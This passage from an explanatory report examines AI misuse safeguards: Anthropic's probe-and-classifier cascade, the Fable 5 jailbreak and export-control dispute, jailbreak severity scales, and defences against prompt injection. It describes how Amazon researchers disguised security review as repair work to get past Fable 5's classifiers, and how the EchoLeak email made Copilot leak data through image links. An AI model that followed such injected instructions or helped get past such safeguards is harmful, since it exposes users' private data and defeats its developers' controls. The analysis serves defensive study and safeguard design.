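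Training is also difficult because each example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the entire exchange, while the probe has to classify every token. Two exchanges might open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, with only one going on to forbidden material. If every token counted equally, training would penalize the probe for calling the opening harmless in one exchange and harmful in the other. The probe would then learn to give this harmless paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful.

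The solution was to weight the tokens unequally. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The weight wₜ is each token's share of the total, and it rises steeply with the token's smoothed logit. The setting τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how steeply. At τ = 1, a token with a smoothed logit of 3 weighs about 400 times (e^6) as much as one with −3.

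In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening therefore gets little weight, and the probe can label it harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. A token with a smoothed logit of 3 gets a heavy weight, and its penalty before weighting is about 3.05, compared with 0.05 for a token at −3. This suits the system because a single false alarm cuts off everything that would have followed.

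Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. The probe let through fewer attacks with either the smoothing or the weighting, and the fewest with both. The best version read all the model's layers and had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, which beat the cascade's small classifier and nearly matched its large one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

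The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test included no adaptive attacks on the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The probe test alone does not settle this, and the later red-teaming of the complete system is more relevant.

### Combining the two scores

In the final design, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier's verdict does not replace the probe's. The system combines their logits:

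final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe with the large classifier helps because they make different mistakes, as do the judges in GovTech's best combinations. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked attacks by suspicion, the probe agreed less with the large classifier than the two classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and the large classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two classifiers did together. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for scoring, which slightly inflates the results for every combination. For the probe and the large classifier, however, equal weights did almost as well.

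The examples below apply the formula to three exchanges, using invented scores and thresholds. An exchange is escalated if its probe score is above 0 and refused if its final score is above 1.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how inspectors enforce a weapons treaty | 2.0 | −3.0 | −0.25 | Continues |
| A disguised request for weapons help | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.68 | Refused |
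| A better-disguised request | −2.0 | Not consulted | None | Continues |

The probe flags the student's question, perhaps because of its subject, but the classifier clears it. In the next exchange, the classifier gives a borderline score of 0.8, which would not be enough for a refusal on its own but is enough when combined with the probe's high score. The last request gets through because the probe never passes it to the classifier. If the classifier had given it a score of 6, the final score would have been 1.6 and the system would have refused it.

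### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs, measuring compute use relative to the rebuilt pair of classifiers. Counts of red-teamers' attempts are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
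| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth of the computation the exchange classifier did, because the probe needs almost none and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Anthropic puts this at about 1% of the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

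Anthropic measured the final system's 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores live traffic without acting on the results. The trial ran on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from the start of December 2025 to the start of January 2026. At these rates, out of a million queries the probe would escalate 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, so some of the 500 may have been real attacks, although Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. Two of the earlier designs had slightly lower refusal rates.

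The 0.38% from 2025 and the 0.073% in the table also measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals that a system screening for chemical weapons caused in 5,000 sampled conversations. The 0.073% is the share of live traffic that Anthropic's rebuilt version of the same two-classifier design refused in its first week. The rebuilt version's list also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. From the rebuilt version's 0.073%, the drop is about 32%.

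### How much thirteen, two, five and one can show

The vulnerability rates are imprecise because they come from only 21 findings in total. If the final system were as weak as the old pair of classifiers, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that it beats the two-stage cascade is weaker. At the cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 50% chance of finding one or none.

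Even this calculation is generous, because it treats every attempt as independent, while a persistent red-teamer may make thousands of closely related ones. The evidence is stronger for reading the whole exchange, which all three newer designs do. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three, less than half the old rate.

The guarded model also changed between tests. The old classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found the classifiers to be the main source of a system's strength.

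For the last two tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for techniques that worked on only a few questions. It also gave the red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria and stopped charging their attempts against a credit balance. Better information and bigger rewards should make red-teamers more effective. Free attempts may encourage them to try more casually, which would lower the number of findings per thousand attempts even if the defence had not improved. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

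Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a technique that works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the final system meets this definition, since it got at least six of the eight questions answered in half the detail of an unguarded model. When they report that nobody found a universal jailbreak against that system, they mean that no technique got all eight answered in that much detail.

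They also disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Bounty results therefore reflect what participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and a determined specialist may do better.

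Time may be a more useful measure than the number of attempts, because it better reflects the effort an attack takes. The single vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any earlier design. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every leading model the institute had tested could be jailbroken, but that the time needed for some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which fits with companies concentrating their strongest safeguards on biology.

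*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that has since produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Such an attack triggers many flags while it searches for a jailbreak, so the paper recommends that companies also look for patterns across large batches of requests.

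## Claude Fable 5 and the severity of a jailbreak

In its weapons tests, Anthropic could grade a jailbreak by how many of eight forbidden questions it got answered. A similar list would be hard to write for computer security, because defenders and attackers do much the same work. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much harm one jailbreak could do, and Anthropic's most capable public model went offline for nearly three weeks.

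### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that check both requests and answers for help with cyberattacks. When they block a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. CyberScoop reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,000 hours of red-teaming inside and outside the company.

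Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and applied export controls to both models on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts that the order came in a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

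On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### Four groups of request

After the relaunch Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not stop. It sorts requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
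|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
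| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it; a block is probably a false alarm |

"Dual use" means that the same work can serve attack or defence. Even some prohibited work has legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because attackers gain far more from it.

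The high-risk group includes work that many security professionals do every day. Whether that work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't verify either from the text of a request. For now, Anthropic therefore blocks legitimate testers as well as attackers.

Finding vulnerabilities is hard to classify because it can be either high or low risk. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find the flaws that other models can find, since defenders need to repair them, but not the ones that normally take a top expert to find. A request to check a program looks the same whether the program contains an easy flaw or a very hard one. The difference may only appear once the model has found something, so a classifier that reads only the request can't reliably separate the two cases.

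### The safety margin

Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this extra band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The example below uses invented scores from 0 (clearly safe) to 1 (clearly dangerous). A threshold of 0.7 leaves a narrow margin, and a threshold of 0.4 leaves a wide one. The disguise is a jailbreak that lowers any request's score by 0.3.

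| Request | Score | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the layout of a web page | 0.1 | Allow | Allow |
| Repair a memory error in the user's own program | 0.5 | Allow | Block |
| Find a common kind of flaw | 0.6 | Allow | Block |
| The same request, disguised | 0.3 | Allow | Allow |
| Write a working exploit | 0.9 | Block | Block |
| The same request, disguised | 0.6 | Allow | Block |

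The disguise gets the attacker a working exploit if the margin is narrow, but if it is wide, the attacker only gets help finding a common kind of flaw, which other models would have given anyway. The wide margin burdens the programmer with the memory error and other honest users, who far outnumber attackers.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far they reach past this margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that would normally be blocked but is unlikely to do harm, like the disguised search for a common flaw. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June minor, including Amazon's.

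### Was the Amazon bypass dangerous?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's bug bounty programme, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request before the order came. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. According to her account, quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then presented the task as ordinary repair work and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test the repairs.

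A script that tests a patch has to trigger the original flaw, so it demonstrates an attack when run against unpatched software. This is probably why Anthropic mentions exploit code where Moussouris mentions tests for patches. She argued that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

In its defence, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

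Many security professionals agreed. An open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the order. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures. The letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the order took tools from defenders while attackers could still use others. Many signatories run or work for companies that use such models every day, so they had a stake in the outcome as well as expertise.

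The government's reasoning is harder to assess, because most of what is public about it comes from Anthropic's statements. Officials cited national security and the existence of a jailbreak. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and had gone only to selected partners, so the Amazon bypass can't fully explain the order. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had played a part.

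The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a better argument for the order. Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was too great a cyber risk for public release, so if people could easily get round the safeguards, the public would have the model Anthropic had held back. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted how quickly the restriction had failed in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

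The argument depends on how much of Mythos's capability a jailbreak restores, and the Amazon test was a poor way to measure that. Weaker models could match Fable 5 on flaws that were already public or that researchers had planted, so the outputs in the report were not evidence of unusual capability. But that result doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on code containing a flaw that only Mythos could find. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but the published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

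Later tests are more reassuring. In July FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, using more than 60 publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, while FAR.AI estimated that it would cost more than $14,200 for Fable 5.

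FAR.AI describes its standard as deliberately modest, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason not to read too much into a pass. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI.

### The new classifier and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to target the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through may contain too little to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

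The 99% is a per-attempt rate for one known technique, which is the easiest thing for a new classifier to learn. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each with a 99% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one got through would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100). However, Anthropic also analyses past use for patterns of misuse.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. These are expected because the researchers' bypass made a security review look like a repair job, and a classifier that catches the disguise will also catch some real repair jobs.

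Security staff had already complained about the original margin. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that the classifier interrupted a search for recent jailbreak research on Fable 5 and moved the conversation to Opus 4.8. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in the way of defenders while the bugs remain in the software. She argues that a false alarm in this field can itself reduce security if it means that a flaw goes unrepaired. That harm falls on the general public as well as the programmer, and a false-positive rate doesn't measure it.

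### Scoring a jailbreak

The Amazon bypass succeeded but, in Anthropic's view, achieved almost nothing, so the company argued that the industry needed a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Developers can't expect to prevent every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Such a proof does not show how long a bypass takes to find or what it unlocks.

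Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up greatly, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
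| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or might as well be |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak can require expert prompting and still give the user nothing more than a free scanner would.

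The scorer adds the four axis scores, and the total places the jailbreak on one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores suits this scale if each point on an axis also represents a several-fold increase, because adding points then amounts to multiplying risks.

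Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a particular output may be alarming enough by itself, no fix may be expected, or the jailbreak may be worse in combination with other unsolved problems. The rule stops a company from using its own judgement to lower a bad result, but the company still chooses the four scores that are added up.

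Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's worked examples cover both ends of the scale, from CJS-0 for a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials to CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

### The same answer in 2021 and today

The most instructive of those examples concerns Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that a huge amount of business software used. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at that time, and then one finding it today.

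Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain is high. Suppose the jailbreak works only on this flaw and a trusted researcher is keeping it secret. Breadth and discoverability are then both zero, and the total badly understates the danger, since the flaw would let an attacker into an enormous number of systems. The rule on raising scores matters here because Anthropic gives a novel, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as its example of an output that justifies a higher level by itself.

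Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the model's answer, which is the same in both cases, now provides no capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is easy, public and works every time.

Applying the same rule to the Amazon bypass would settle the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. If eight other models could do what Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was a CJS-0. But that rating depends on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself, on a small set of flaws.

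The baseline of existing tools includes other companies' models, so the release of one powerful and poorly guarded model lowers the score of jailbreaks against every other model. That is reasonable for measuring how much danger one more jailbreak adds, but the score would be a bad guide to the total danger, which would have gone up.

### Who grades, and who can report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object that developers apply such scales to their own products. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to understate the severity of a successful one. In the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a published rubric and an appeal to an independent expert. Later, they propose an outside clearing house that would take in reports, grade them and coordinate fixes.

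Their criticism also covers how companies handle reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws.

Anthropic's new programme is more open. It takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Anyone may submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay bounties. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks does, but participants must apply and be accepted, and must keep their findings secret unless Anthropic consents.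 Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure that the Fable 5 suspension put on the company, since the weapons risk is hardly smaller than the cyber risk.

Resilient Cyber makes a different objection, based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's scale. For years US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, although the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. The government has since replaced that approach. Anthropic's four axes have a similar gap, because they don't cover the systems and data that an application lets the model reach.

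### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It keeps the moving baseline and the four axes, with slightly different names for the axes, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. Each axis now runs from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical.

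The main change is that capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. In a plain sum, a technique that helps attackers only slightly can get a higher rating by being public, easy and broad, and the ceiling limits that increase. The Forum also says that a zero means the developer should handle the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security practice, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

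Whoever uses the framework still assigns the rating, and the Forum's members are the companies whose models it would grade. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet and is taking comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

Anthropic kept the two-model arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, again as one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is on general release with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Applications let Anthropic check who is asking, which a classifier can't do. This could help professional testers whose work Fable's classifiers block, though individual researchers without an employer in the field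 may find it harder to qualify.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause applies to models that come after Fable 5.2. A wider safety margin would make a stronger model safe to release sooner, but it would block even more honest work. To catch more attacks without doing that, Anthropic needs classifiers that are better at telling a repair from an attack.

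## EchoLeak and why tools raise the stakes of injection

Fable 5's own users got past its safeguards, trying to get more out of the model than Anthropic allowed. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, put innocent users at risk. An outsider could have stolen a company's confidential information by sending one email to an employee who used the assistant.

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams and the Office programs, where employees ask it to summarise their mail or check on a project. Before answering, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open and adds the most relevant ones to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Because anyone can send an employee mail, a stranger's email and an internal report can end up in the same input.

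### One email and no clicks

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* from published material, but they did not repeat it.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question and its search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model then follows the instructions, copying sensitive details from the other documents into the web address of an image in its answer. When the program that displays the answer tries to load the image, the request carries those details to the attacker's server.

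Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to cite it.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own. The data would have leaked as a side effect of displaying an answer, so checking outgoing messages would not have caught it.

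### Three controls with one gap each

EchoLeak got past three of Microsoft's controls. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the researchers worded their email as a normal request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write a link. A content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load material from, blocked images from unknown servers. But one Microsoft service on that list would fetch an outside address on request, so the data could travel through it.

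Each control tested only the wording of an email, the form of a link or the host of an image. None tested whether a stranger's text was controlling what happened to private documents, which is the underlying fault that Aim Security calls an "LLM scope violation".

Having three controls also helped less than it might seem, because their gaps were not random. An attacker with access to the product can look for a gap in one control at a time. An attack that combines the gaps should then keep working until Microsoft closes one of them. If each control instead missed one attack in ten at random, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three.

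Reddy and Gujral suggest that such assistants should answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asks for it. That would stop the attack without anyone having to recognise it, but an employee asking about a project would no longer see a client's emails about it by default. They also compare several such defences in a table, based on reasoning because they ran no experiments.

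Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. The changes reportedly remove certain links and images from external email and add an option to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used the flaw, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker accessed sensitive user data.

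The only known data thefts using EchoLeak were demonstrations by researchers, so Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known case of an injection causing concrete data theft in a production system is too strong. Willison (2025) also pointed out that researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen products, though in the examples he had in mind, the victim still had to click a link.

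### What tools change

EchoLeak needed only an assistant that could search and display. Agents with more tools are more exposed, for three reasons.

Tools expose the model to more untrusted text. GovTech's judge reads only the user's messages, but an agent with tools takes in text from people the user has never met, some of it without the user's involvement. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals testing calendar invitations that contain instructions, which can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts them. Tool descriptions are another source of untrusted text, because the model reads them to learn how to use the tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a scan by the company Ox Security of servers that connect agents to tools. Of the servers flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions.

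The agent also holds the user's privileges. EchoLeak's attacker could not log in to Copilot or open internal files, but Copilot had the employee's access. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani similarly writes that web agents become more valuable targets as they gain the ability to send email, run commands or make payments. In a 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

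Finally, an agent's actions can take effect before anyone reads about them. A person can ignore a strange answer from a chatbot, but ignoring a payment that has already gone out doesn't reverse it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test on Manus, an agent that its owner can connect to a Gmail account. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email containing disguised code. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it, and only then warned the owner that the email was suspicious. The code was harmless, and the company behind Manus has fixed the flaw.

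### A small risk taken many times

An agent reads a lot of text, so even a small chance of failure adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, as in the example of Fable 5's new classifier. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

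| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the overall risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, a developer has to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

Real attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends the same email to the same agent 100 times, every attempt may fail for the same reason, which would put the true risk far below 63%. But an attacker can also raise the risk by learning from each failure and changing the wording. The formula fits best when many different injections reach an agent, or when one attacker writes to many employees of a company and needs only one of their assistants to comply.

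A 1% success rate is realistic for crude injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 injections found on real sites. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial ones such as GPT. In six runs the model pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it.

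Models also complied more often when they received a page as plain text (3.9% of runs) than when they received its HTML (1.1%). Most of these injections are invisible to human visitors, and the HTML contains signs that they are hidden, which are lost when software extracts only the text. However, a fifth of the HTML runs failed because the longer input exceeded some models' limits. The models had no tools and only one task, so the rates for complete agents could be higher or lower.

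### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If some injections will always get through, a developer can still limit what a successful one achieves. Five days after the EchoLeak disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

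An attacker could give Copilot instructions, and Copilot had access to data worth stealing and a way to send it out. Taking away any one of these prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should validate them in another reliable way. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, such as deleting files or spending money, so it covers damage as well as theft.

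The online shop's assistant fails both tests. It reads couriers' and sellers' pages, can open the customer's orders and address, and can send email and issue refunds. A seller's page could contain instructions to email the address to a stranger or to refund an order that arrived safely.

| Version of the assistant | Has the lethal trifecta? | Breaks the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
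| Cannot send email | No, if it has no other way out | Yes, because it can issue refunds |
| Cannot send email, and staff approve every refund | No, if it has no other way out | No |
| Sends email and issues refunds, but reads no outside pages | No, if customers count as trusted | No, if customers count as trusted |

Removing email prevents the theft only if the assistant has no other way to send data out, and EchoLeak shows how easily a developer can overlook one. Nominally, Copilot could read data but not send it. If the shop's assistant can load images or visit URLs that it has written itself, it can leak an address without email. Meta gives the similar example of a travel assistant, which it would let visit only URLs from trusted sources.

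The approval has to come from the right person. A customer can confirm an email sent in their name, but not their own refund, since a dishonest customer would approve it. The shop's staff would have to approve refunds, and the shop would lose much of the saving from automation. People who get too many approval requests also stop checking them carefully, and Meta lists users who blindly confirm a warning among the ways its rule can fail.

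In the last version, the shop takes parcel updates from the courier as fixed codes instead of web pages. That keeps out third parties, but the customer still types into the conversation and may be an attacker. The shop can reduce the damage by capping refunds and giving the assistant only that customer's records.

Neither test helps with an agent's mistakes. The assistant that cancelled a birthday present because of a vague request could do so with no untrusted text in its input. Meta says the rule is not meant for agents' mistakes, or for less serious effects of injection such as a false statement in an answer.

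### Limiting the damage without detecting the attack

Some researchers go further and design agents that can be safe without recognising an attack. The best-known example is CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It uses two models. One writes the steps of the task as a short program, using the user's request but no outside text. The other reads the outside text but has no tools and can only return pieces of information. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and refuses tool calls that break the developer's rules.

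Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund if the courier has lost their parcel. The program would look up the order, have the second model extract the parcel's status from the courier's page, and issue a refund if the status is "lost". Instructions on the page can't add a step that emails the customer's address to someone, because the model that wrote the program never saw the page. The page could still give a false status and cause a wrongful refund, so the shop would need to keep its refund limit.

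This protection makes the agent less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Developers also have to write and maintain the rules. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request alone. If a customer asks the assistant to return shoes the way the seller wants, the planning model doesn't have access to the steps because they are on the seller's page. Sandboxes also limit damage without judging any text, by restricting the files and systems an agent can access.

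### Injections on the public web

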